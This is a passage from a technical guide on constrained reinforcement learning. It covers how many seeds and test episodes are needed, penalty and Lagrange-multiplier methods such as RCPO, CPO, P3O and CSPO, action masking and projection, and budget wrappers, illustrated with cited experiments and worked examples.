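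Sahu and Pandey trained on every combination of three separately collected data sets and eight seeds. On the button task, the choice of data accounted for 48 per cent of the variance and the seed for about 10 per cent. About a third came from differences between runs that neither explained, and one configuration that they trained twice reached 5 per cent the first time and 86 per cent the second. The data sets have to be collected separately. When Sahu and Pandey drew subsets from a single collection, the standard deviation halved and none of 24 runs failed badly, compared with three of ten when they collected new data each time.

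### How many seeds and test episodes

If a fraction f of seeds fails, the chance that n seeds all succeed is (1 − f)^n. The table shows how likely an unreliable method is to succeed on every seed when only a few are run.

| Seeds that fail in the long run | Chance that 5 all succeed | Chance that 10 all succeed | Seeds needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
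| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

Each trained policy also needs enough test episodes. If its violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p of about 3/n, which is 6 per cent after 50 episodes without a violation, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. One violation in n episodes raises the bound to about 4.7/n and proves that the policy does not satisfy the hard constraint.

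Testing each policy on more episodes does not make up for training on too few seeds. A thousand episodes without a violation from each of five policies give strong evidence about those five policies, but a method that fails on 20 per cent of seeds would still produce five good policies about a third of the time.

A reasonable procedure is:

1. Before training, define a successful seed, for example as one with no violation in 300 test episodes and at least 90 per cent of the task return of the best known feasible policy. The second condition catches learners that have given up.
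2. Choose the penalty and other settings with a few seeds, then set those seeds aside.
3. Train five new seeds. If two or more fail, fix the method before spending more on it.
4. Otherwise continue to 14 seeds. If all 14 succeed, a failure rate of 20 per cent or more is unlikely.
5. Test every final policy on new episodes, under the conditions in which it will run.

Comparing two methods takes more seeds than checking one. Detecting a difference Δ in mean score 80 per cent of the time, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about 16σ²/Δ² seeds per method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For σ = 0.05, Verma's practical guide to training language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026), gives 16 seeds per method for a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. The formula is less suitable when runs split into successes and failures. Showing that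 a change cuts the share of failed seeds from 20 to 5 per cent takes about 75 seeds per method. Few projects with large models can run that many, and those that can't should report a difference between methods as tentative.

### What to report

- **Every seed's task return and violation rate.** *MLToolBench* lists its three runs one by one and did not choose a seed or a checkpoint by its test score. A short table like that lets readers see a split that a mean would hide.
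- **The share of feasible seeds**, with the number of seeds and of test episodes behind it. "Nine of ten seeds had no violation in 300 episodes" is a claim that someone else can check.
- **Violations during training as well as after it.** On a humanoid walking task with a speed limit, Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained methods over the whole of training. All four met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it along the way, one of them by more than the entire budget on average. This matters most on a physical robot.
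- **Whether the test used sampled or most-probable actions.** *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* trained with sampled actions and tested with deterministic ones. If a policy takes a forbidden shortcut with probability 1 per cent, it breaks the rule in one episode out of 100 when it samples and never when it takes the most probable action. At 51 per cent, taking the most probable action breaks the rule every time. The test should match the way the policy will run.
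- **How the designers chose the hyperparameters**, including M, and how many settings they tried for each method. On a block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81 by lowering PPO's clipping value from 0.3 to 0.1. That put all three ahead of a method that had been beating them.
- **What the policy actually does.** Henderson and colleagues found that a simulated swimmer could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve looked like success, and only a recording revealed that it was not swimming.

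The size of the test set belongs in the report too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points from the evaluation seed alone. One of the tests had only 30 questions, so one lucky answer raised the score by more than 3 points.

### Keeping the best of many seeds

An unreliable training method can still be useful when only one good solution is needed. An engineer who wants a delivery schedule or a design for a part can train 20 learners, check the results and keep the best. If only 20 per cent of seeds succeed, 14 runs have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

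A program can easily check a fixed solution, such as the arrival times in a timetable. A policy that acts in a random environment is harder to check, because the best result among many policies may be partly due to luck. A policy with a violation rate of 1 per cent per episode has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation. Among 20 such policies, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. The remedy is to test the chosen policy again on 300 new episodes, or to test all 20 policies on 600 episodes each from the start.

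Training scores are not a safe way to choose between seeds. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), runs with similar training statistics had test success rates ranging from 26 to 67 per cent. The seed with the highest training success, 46 per cent, came sixth in the tests, while the seed that came first had a training success of only 39 per cent. The learner did not use policy gradients, but the problem is not specific to its method.

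Presenting the best run as typical of a method is misleading. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a search for the best random seed, and Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the top few of their runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes this as a multiple-comparisons problem, in which trying enough seeds makes a good result likely even if the method has not improved. For example, if ten equally good models each answer 30 per cent of questions correctly on average, the best of them will score about 43 per cent on a 30-question test. Anyone who publishes a selected run should therefore say how many runs they trained and give the results of the others.

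## Adjusting the penalty during training

Choosing the penalty weight M by hand requires training with several random seeds for each value tried. A multiplier replaces that search by adjusting the weight during training, raising it when measured violations exceed a chosen limit and lowering it when they do not.

Let λ be the multiplier, d the limit and Ĉ the average cost per episode in the latest batch. The policy trains on the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of a step. After each batch the multiplier becomes

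$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta(\hat C - d)\big),$$

where β is the multiplier's learning rate. The rule comes from the *Lagrangian*, the expression E[R] − λ(E[C] − d). Training moves the policy's parameters uphill on this expression and λ downhill, and downhill for λ means up whenever the expected cost exceeds d.

### Lag, overshoot and oscillation

Suppose we allow the forbidden shortcut in 10 per cent of episodes of the ten-step example. An episode counts as 1 if it contains the shortcut and 0 otherwise, so Ĉ is the violation rate p. The gradient for the parameter at step 4 is p(1 − p)(1 − λ). We use exact gradients and set the policy learning rate to 4 and β to 2, values large enough to show the effect within a few updates.

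At the first update the multiplier λ is still 0, so the policy moves towards the shortcut and p rises from 50 to 73 per cent. The same update raises λ to 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. This is still below the penalty threshold of 1, so the second update raises p again, to 76 per cent, and adds 2 × (0.73 − 0.1) = 1.26 to λ. p starts to fall only at the third update.

| After update | Violation rate | Multiplier |
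|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 76% | 2.06 |
| 3 | 59% | 3.38 |
| 4 | 13% | 4.37 |
| 5 | 3% | 4.43 |
| 25 | 0.6% | 0.82 |

The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps growing until p drops below the limit, and by then it is more than four times the threshold. It takes much longer to come down, because the violation rate can exceed the limit by up to 90 percentage points but can undershoot it by only 10. λ therefore falls by at most 0.2 per update and needs 20 updates to get back below 1. The policy then drifts slowly towards the shortcut with almost no penalty to stop it, and before update 80 about half of all episodes break the rule again.

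The average violation rate over a full cycle is within the limit, but hardly any policy in the cycle has a rate close to 10 per cent. The quality of the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops.

Smaller learning rates slow this cycle but do not remove it. The expected return here is linear in p, so no fixed weight makes 10 per cent the only best rate. The same is true in the bounded-risk example of Massiani and colleagues. An entropy bonus damps the cycle because it makes the best p change gradually with λ. At a temperature of 1, λ = 3.2 makes 10 per cent the best rate.

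Another remedy comes from control engineering. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual update acts like integral control, which responds only to accumulated error. CPPO-PID, a method from 2020, adds a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. In the example, adding five times the current excess would give a weight of 2 at the first update, and p would fall to 27 per cent instead of rising to 73 per cent.

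### RCPO and the torque experiment

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) combines a multiplier, λ, with a critic. Its method, RCPO, updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. The order matters because the critic predicts the penalised return, so its predictions go out of date whenever λ changes. The policy also needs time to respond before its violation rate shows whether the new λ is right.

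The policy and critic train on the discounted sum of costs because a critic can learn it from individual time steps. The actual constraint may take another form, such as an average over the episode or a probability of failure. The multiplier update therefore uses the actual constraint, measured on complete episodes.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy with probability 1, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the constraint. Without a critic, the same condition applies to the constraint cost. An uncapped λ eventually makes the cost outweigh the reward, so the policy descends to a local minimum of the cost. Their example is a robot with a limit on average torque. Applying no torque is feasible and is a local minimum, so the proof works if gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting point. However, the robot doesn't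 move under that policy. The theorem guarantees a feasible policy but not a useful one, so a learner in the inaction trap still satisfies it.

If the assumption fails, the policy can stop at a local minimum that still violates the constraint. The multiplier then rises to the designer's cap, and the penalty discourages violations without guaranteeing that the policy satisfies the constraint.

In the main experiment, six simulated robots trained with PPO for a million steps each, with average torque limited to 25 per cent. The table gives the final reward, with average torque in brackets.

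| Robot | No penalty | λ fixed at 0.1 | λ fixed at 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 17 (32.8%) | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
| Walker | 3,364 (24.6%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) | 606 (24.3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
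| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, the four-legged Ant met the limit and kept three quarters of its reward. The same weight stopped HalfCheetah from running at all, and the swimmer lost most of its reward without using less torque. A weight of 100 did the Ant little harm, but the humanoid earned less reward and used more torque than it did with no penalty.

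RCPO avoided these failures, but it met the limit on only three of the six robots. It narrowly missed on the other three, results that Tessler and colleagues call "near feasible". The Ant finished ten points below the limit, so the multiplier may have overshot. RCPO failed most clearly on the walker, which met the limit when trained with no penalty. With RCPO, the walker earned less than a fifth as much reward and ended slightly above the limit.

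"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" (RCPO) also includes a gridworld experiment in which a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and the shorter routes pass more rocks. The constraint capped the probability of failure at 1 per cent in one version and 50 per cent in the other. RCPO converged faster and more steadily than a multiplier method without a critic.

Tessler and colleagues also warn that a large fixed penalty can trap the learner early in training. A multiplier that starts at zero gives the learner some time to learn the task first. How much time depends on β and on how often the learner violates the constraint early on.

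The theory's time scales seem to matter less in practice. In the robot experiments, the critic's learning rate was half the policy's, although the proof needs the critic to be faster. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a reproduction on HalfCheetah that went further and gave the multiplier a higher learning rate than the policy. The robot still learned to run within the torque limit. The fixed weights did not carry over, however. A weight of 1 left the reproduced robot with a reward of about 1,500, while a tenth of that had stopped the original one. Even for the same robot and the same algorithm, a published penalty weight is only a rough guide. (Anyone reusing the code printed there should check the multiplier update, which subtracts a variable called `constraint_lambda` where the formula subtracts the limit.)

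### Constrained policy optimisation and the benchmarks

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), from 2017, calculates a new weight at every update instead of carrying one forward. It predicts how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the policy close to the old one. The predictions are linear and the measure of closeness is quadratic, so a formula gives the best step. The multiplier in that formula applies only to the current update, so it doesn't accumulate past violations. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost.

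The weak point is the prediction. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a worst-case bound for a closely related update. After one step, the cost can exceed the limit by as much as

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A,$$

where ε is the permitted KL divergence between the old and new policies and A is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of A is 1,400. A guarantee that loose is of no practical use.

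In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei published Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. They used it to compare CPO, whose development Achiam had led, with versions of PPO and TRPO that add a multiplier. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, summarise the result by saying that the simpler methods performed comparably or better. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same on one of these tasks, where CPO earned a high reward but its cost stayed above the limit.

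Belouadah and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer versions of the tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds.

| Task | PPO with multiplier, reward | Cost | CPO, reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| PointButton | 9.1 | 24.1 | 7.0 | 25.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
| CarButton | 0.5 | 25.8 | 0.9 | 33.3 |
| Ant, speed limit | 3,134 | 24.3 | 3,056 | 19.6 |
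| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,415 | 25.5 | 6,213 | 18.3 |

CPO had the higher cost on all four navigation tasks, as in 2019. On these two running tasks, CPO stayed well below the cost limit and lost only 2 or 3 per cent of the reward. The 2019 result therefore seems to hold for cluttered navigation but not in general. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the worst runs, so they may make both methods look better than they are.

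### Exact and smooth penalties

A penalty can also apply only to the excess over the limit. If g is the average cost minus the limit d, the learner maximises E[R] − κ·max(0, g), where κ is a fixed weight. P3O, by Zhang and colleagues, adds such a term to PPO's clipped objective.

The shape of the penalty determines whether a finite weight can enforce the constraint. In the earlier problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, the quadratic penalty p(1 − x)² put the minimum at p/(1 + p), which is below 1 for every finite p. A linear penalty p(1 − x) for x below 1 puts the minimum at p/2 until p reaches 2, and exactly at 1 for every larger p. The objective has a slope of 2 at the boundary, so a penalty at least that steep keeps x from falling below 1. A quadratic penalty has zero slope at the boundary, so it can balance the objective only where x already violates the constraint, and the violation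 shrinks to zero only as p grows without limit. Penalties that recover the constrained solution at a finite weight are called *exact*.

Zhang and colleagues prove that P3O's penalty is exact once κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, but the result can fail when the two are equal. In the ten-step example with a 10 per cent limit, that multiplier is 1, and at κ = 1 every violation rate from 10 to 100 per cent is equally good. For any κ above 1, the best rate is exactly 10 per cent. A fixed weight works here because it applies only to the amount by which the average exceeds the limit, not to every violation.

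The finite weight matters because P3O evaluates each new policy on data from the old one, and the worst-case error grows in proportion to κ. Sampling noise is another reason to avoid a very large κ. If the true violation rate is exactly at the 10 per cent limit, a batch of 32 episodes will still exceed the limit 40 per cent of the time, and the full penalty then applies. With κ = 20, these penalties push the policy's violation rate well below the limit.

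On a task where a four-legged robot must circle without leaving a safe zone, P3O achieved a reward of 254 at a cost of 46 over five seeds, under a cost limit of 50. PPO with a multiplier achieved 190 at a cost of 28, and CPO achieved 214 at a cost of 58. P3O's advantage came largely from using more of the permitted cost.

Gao and colleagues argue that a linear penalty is too weak after a severe violation. Their method, EPO, uses a linear penalty near the limit, a quadratic one far from it and an equal mix of the two in between. Their proof that the mixture converges to the constrained solution requires the penalty weight to go to infinity, while a finite weight is enough in their proof for the purely linear penalty. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, EPO met the limit on eight of nine tasks and missed it by 0.2 on the other, but it usually earned less reward than the best methods.

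### Acting before the limit

P3O's penalty is zero until the measured cost passes the limit. Two recent methods make it start earlier.

IP3O, which Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2025, keeps the linear penalty above the limit and extends it smoothly below. For negative g, the penalty is

$$\alpha\,(e^{g/\alpha}-1),$$

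which is slightly negative and so rewards the learner for staying inside. The slope is the same on both sides of the limit and fades with distance, so there is little to gain from retreating very far. A larger α makes the incentive reach further.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic barrier instead. Its method, PCPO, has the same abbreviation as an unrelated method from 2020. An ordinary barrier, −log(−g)/τ, rises to infinity at the limit and is undefined beyond it, so training cannot start from a policy that breaks the constraint. For g ≥ −1/τ², PCPO replaces the barrier with a straight line of slope τ.

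Both methods keep the policy some distance inside the limit. The table shows the optimum under each penalty in the ten-step example with a limit of 10 per cent.

| Penalty | Setting | Best violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | κ = 10 | 15% |
| Quadratic | κ = 100 | 10.5% |
| Linear (P3O) | any κ above 1 | 10% |
| IP3O | weight 2, α = 0.05 | 6.5% |
| IP3O | weight 4, α = 0.05 | 3.1% |
| PCPO's barrier | τ = 20 | 5% |
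| PCPO's barrier | τ = 100 | 9% |

The IP3O rows contradict the paper's theorem that any weight at or above the Lagrange multiplier gives a solution of the original problem. Here that is true only when the weight equals the multiplier. Above it, the incentive that applies inside the limit outweighs the reward, so the policy commits fewer violations than the limit permits. Erring in this direction is welcome for a safety rule, but the weight and α then jointly determine how cautious the policy is.

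Hazra and colleagues report the fewest violations overall in two of three families of simulated tasks. In the third, they set α to 0.1, and the policy often exceeded the limit while earning much more reward.

PCPO met the cost limit on all four running tasks in its main comparison, over six seeds, and earned the highest reward of the methods that did. On HalfCheetah, where the limit was 450, PCPO earned a reward of 3,747 at a cost of 432, whereas TRPO with a multiplier earned 3,303 at a cost of 515. PCPO also adds an exploration bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect the cost. The bonus depends on the absolute size of the effect, so it favours actions that raise the cost as much as actions that lower it, which seems at odds with its stated purpose of keeping the policy within the limit.

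### Steadying the multiplier

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the multiplier and adds an immediate correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The effective weight is

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

where ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters. If a small change in the parameters lowers the cost a great deal, the correction is small, which avoids overshooting. If the cost barely responds, the correction is large. It vanishes within the limit, so the solution of the constrained problem stays the same.

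In the ten-step example, the initial excess is 0.4 and the slope is 0.25. With α = 0.3, the value used for navigation tasks, the correction is 0.3 × 0.4/0.25² ≈ 1.9. This is above the threshold, so the first update lowers the violation rate to 28 per cent, whereas the plain multiplier raised it to 73 per cent.

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks in its comparison, while PPO with a plain multiplier did so on five. But on HalfCheetah, CSPO earned a reward of 2,008, less than the 2,871 earned by FOCOPS, which also met the limit. CSPO's correction also depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient. Belouadah and colleagues warn that this estimate may be noisy when costs are sparse, which is the case when violations of a hard constraint are rare.

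Sun and colleagues' method, FCPO, combines an exact penalty with a cap on how far each update can move the policy. It gives each constraint a *slack variable*, the amount by which the cost is under or over its limit, and penalises only the overshoot. Any policy, however unsafe, is then a valid starting point. Each update improves the policy, adjusts the slack and adjusts the multiplier in turn. The resulting weight on the cost combines accumulated error, current error and the expected change in cost, much like the weight in CPPO-PID.

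FCPO earned the highest reward on all eight test tasks and met the limit on six. Changing its penalty weight from 5 to 40 made little difference in training. But the test results come from models trained with one seed and evaluated with ten, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the method trains. The entries for CPO and P3O on one task are also identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

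### Leaving a margin

A simpler precaution is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. In the x² example, a quadratic penalty with p = 10 gives x = 0.91 when the target is 1, and exactly x = 1 when the target is 1.1. The margin offsets the violation that a smooth penalty leaves, and it can also allow for random variation between episodes.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, worked out a way to choose the margin. Their simulated reactor grows a microorganism that produces a blue pigment. One constraint caps the nitrate concentration and another caps the pigment relative to the biomass. Both must hold throughout the batch with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The procedure has four steps:

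1. Train a policy with REINFORCE and a quadratic penalty, with no margin.
2. Simulate 500 batches, and for each constraint at each time step set a provisional margin equal to the gap between the average and a high percentile.
3. Multiply all the margins by a common factor, retrain from the previous policy and count how many of 500 new batches satisfy every constraint.
4. Raise or lower the factor, halving the search range each time, until a lower confidence bound on the success rate reaches 99 per cent.

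The final policy stayed within both limits and reached a product concentration of 0.159. The policy without a margin reached 0.172 but broke one constraint midway and the other towards the end. The margin therefore reduced the product concentration by about 8 per cent.

With 500 batches and 99 per cent confidence, the bound reaches 99 per cent only if no batch fails. A single failure lowers it to 98.7 per cent. The search also keeps one passing policy out of several, so the final policy needs testing on a fresh set of simulations, as does a policy chosen as the best of many seeds.

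This procedure counts whole episodes that break no constraint, so its margin applies directly to a hard constraint. A margin on average cost gives much weaker protection. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with a mean cost of 10 that incurs a cost of 100 in every tenth episode. That policy would still pass if the designer tightened the budget from 25 to 11.

### What the weight cannot fix

Most multiplier methods limit the average cost, which Petsagkourakis and colleagues consider inadequate for most engineering problems. Setting the limit to zero makes the average constraint equivalent to a hard one, but it prevents much of the adjustment described above. Because the measured cost Ĉ is never negative, Ĉ − 0 isn't either, so the multiplier can never fall. In the ten-step example with the same learning rates, it reaches 4.8 after four updates.

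The damage is greater if some violations are unavoidable. If random faults break the rule in 1 per cent of episodes whatever the learner does, λ rises by at least 0.02 per update. After 5,000 updates it exceeds 100, and noise from the penalty overwhelms the task reward. A designer who wants a limit of zero should therefore cap λ, and treat its staying at the cap as a sign that the rule may be impossible to satisfy. A tiny positive limit is only a partial remedy, because λ would still fall slowly. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, it could fall by at most 0.002 per update, so undoing an overshoot from 1 to 4.4 would take at least 1,700 updates.

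The newer penalties also lose their special features when the limit is zero. The excess over the limit is then the violation rate, so P3O's κ becomes an ordinary fixed penalty M and has to exceed the same threshold. IP3O and PCPO cannot act early, because there is no region below the limit. CSPO's theory assumes that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative.

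Changing the weight λ also doesn't help identify which action caused a violation, because λ multiplies the cost of every step equally. P3O, IP3O, FCPO and CSPO all train a separate critic for the cost, and any credit assignment comes from that critic. Unlike the predictions of RCPO's combined critic, its predictions don't become outdated when λ changes. But like any other critic, it needs a flag or a running total in the state when the simulator reports violations only at the end of an episode.

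## Enforcing the constraint outside the reward

The methods so far let the learner break a rule and then penalize the violation. When software can detect in advance that an action would break a rule, it can remove the action from the available choices, replace it with a permitted one, or block it once a limit has been reached. For the rules this covers, nobody has to choose M, and there is no penalty that could be attributed to the wrong actions.

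### Action masking

A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Masking replaces the logit of a forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with four actions that each have a logit of 1, the third of which is forbidden. The table shows the gradients for an episode in which the learner takes the first action and receives a return of 1.

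| | First | Second | Third (forbidden) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the update with a mask is still a policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The update follows the gradient of the policy that the network and mask form together.

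In the ten-step example, masking the shortcut at step 4 leaves the detour as the only action there, so its probability is 1 and the gradient for that step is zero. The return is then the number of shortcuts taken at the other nine steps. For each of those steps, signal equals noise after 8 episodes, compared with 89 under a penalty of 10 and 9,809 under a penalty of 100. The mask also removes the harm done through shared parameters. With the shared parameter w, the average update now raises the score of every permitted shortcut by 2.5η, whereas at M = 100 it lowered each score by 22η.

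A mask can follow rules that change while the system runs. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) trained PPO to decide which job a workshop should process next. When a machine breaks down, the software masks it and the policy picks the best remaining option without retraining.

### When the update ignores the mask

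A common mistake is to sample actions with the mask but compute the update without it. Suppose all three permitted actions in the example earn 1, so the policy should not change. The correct gradients average to zero, but the unmasked ones average −0.25 for the forbidden action's logit and +0.08 for each of the others. If all three actions earn −1 instead, the signs flip and the update raises the forbidden action's logit. An accurate baseline cancels this drift on average, but errors in the critic reintroduce it.

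PPO adds a second problem if the code stores the old probability with the mask applied but computes the new one without it. The ratio of new to old probability is then 0.25/0.33 = 0.75 before any parameter has changed. This is below the usual lower clipping limit of 0.8, so clipping blocks the update for every action with a negative advantage, and the learner can at first reinforce actions but not discourage them. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, ignoring the mask in the update produced the abrupt policy changes described earlier.

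Language-model training can introduce the same error unintentionally. Many systems generate text with *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and so acts as a mask that changes with every token. According to a survey in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), 7 of the 55 trainers, reports and recipes that disclosed their training sampler used one that did not match the update, with no correction. In single runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the final entropy was 3.63 with truncated sampling and an uncorrected update, 0.69 with p = 1, and 0.54 when the update used the same truncated set as the sampler. PPO-style probability ratios left 98 per cent of the entropy drift after one update and amplified it sevenfold over four.

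There are two simple fixes. The training code can save the mask for each token and apply it again inside its own softmax, or the sampler can stop truncating. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* (2026) sampled without truncation, and the KL divergence between the sampling and training policies stayed around 0.001.

### Replacing an invalid action

Instead of masking invalid actions, the simulator can let the learner choose any action and correct the invalid choices. Lassoued and colleagues compared the two approaches on a problem with 15 jobs, 15 machines and random breakdowns, training for 5 million steps. In the unmasked version, the simulator replaced each invalid choice with a random valid one. Reward rose steadily with the mask but fluctuated and ended lower without it. The paper gives this result only as a training curve, so the size of the gap and its variation between seeds are unclear.

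Random replacement is a weak baseline for masking. An invalid choice has exactly the same value as a random valid one, so an untrained learner has almost no reason to avoid it. Lassoued and colleagues left out a penalised version, partly because penalties would lower the reward they used to measure performance. They could have avoided this by reporting the task reward separately. Their results support masking over random replacement but don't show how masking compares with a penalty.

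### Projecting a continuous action

Masking needs a list of separate actions. When the action is a set of continuous quantities, such as motor torques or valve positions, software can instead replace the proposed action a with the nearest permitted one:

$$a' = \arg\min_{x \in F(s)} \lVert x - a \rVert,$$

where F(s) is the set of actions permitted in state s. If a heater's output must not exceed 1 and the policy proposes 1.3, the heater runs at 1. No violation occurs, so the return contains no charge for one.

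Projection discards some information. Proposals of 1.3 and 3 both become 1 and receive the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this *action aliasing*. If the projection is part of the environment, the reward does not favor 1.3 over 3, and proposals can drift far outside the permitted set. If the projection is a layer of the policy, the gradient has to pass through it, and the projection's slope is zero here because a small change in the proposal leaves the output at 1. The usual remedy is a penalty on the distance between the proposed and executed actions. This reintroduces a weight to tune, but the penalty is immediate and applies only to the corrected action.

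### Penalty, multiplier and projection in heating control

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of enforcing a rule that every zone of a simulated commercial building must stay within its comfort band. All three used the same learner, PPO, which controlled each zone's airflow and heating every five minutes. The loss was a weighted sum of discomfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2).

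The first version trained directly on this loss, with a fixed penalty weight on discomfort. The second used a multiplier. The third projected each proposed action onto the set of actions that a simple heat model predicted would keep the zone in its band. All three used the same network and training length. The table gives results, in thousandths per step, on four building-and-climate combinations kept out of training. The first two rows average three seeds, and the last two average two longer runs. The loss includes discomfort.

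| Training steps | Fixed penalty: loss | Discomfort | Multiplier: loss | Discomfort | Projection: loss | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 | 21.9 | 93.2 | 21.3 | 61.4 | 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 | 5.7 | 46.6 | 2.2 | 43.7 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 | 10.1 | 37.8 | 0.6 | 40.0 | 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.6 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

Projection kept discomfort low from the first test, at 50,000 steps, when its discomfort was about 150 times lower than that of the other two versions. Discomfort never reached zero because the heat model is approximate. The multiplier had the lowest loss by the end, but its discomfort was still 12 times that of projection. The multiplier is therefore the better choice when the weighted total matters most, and projection is better when the comfort band is a hard constraint. The ranking by loss is tentative because each version had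 only two long runs, but the gap in discomfort is much larger than the differences between runs.

The fixed penalty failed even though it was large enough in theory. Chen and colleagues estimated that avoiding one unit of discomfort required about 0.15 units of energy and carbon on the weighted scale, so the penalty weight of 0.6 was four times the threshold. They suggest that the failure was a credit-assignment problem across space instead of time. All zones share one reward per step, so a zone that gets too cold lowers the reward for the actions in every other zone. Projection avoids this by checking each zone separately.

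In both long runs, the learner with projected actions began to waste energy after about 1.3 million steps. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause. One possible cause is that the update credits the proposed action while the building receives the projected one. The gradient is still correct because the projection is part of the environment, but different proposals can project to the same action, and this aliasing could let the proposals drift.

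A model good enough for projection may also be good enough for planning actions directly. Chen and colleagues wrote a planner that uses the heat model to find the cheapest action predicted to keep every zone in its band. On a public leaderboard with other buildings, the planner scored 0.012 (lower is better), while the learned policies scored 0.035 with the multiplier, 0.050 with projection and 0.059 with the fixed penalty. Planning with the model alone is worth trying before training a policy with projection.

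Chen and colleagues also tested how well a penalty weight transfers by replacing the planner's hard limit, which needs no weight, with a penalty. The best weight on 30 training scenarios matched the hard limit to within 0.2 per cent. On 48 new buildings, the same weight was 3.9 per cent worse because some buildings and climates needed a larger weight.

### Budget wrappers

A limit on a total can be enforced with a *budget wrapper*, a layer of software around the environment that keeps track of the remaining budget b. The wrapper subtracts each action's cost from b and permits only actions that cost no more than what is left, so b cannot fall below zero. The *null action*, doing nothing, has zero cost, so it remains available even when the budget is spent and every action with a cost is blocked.

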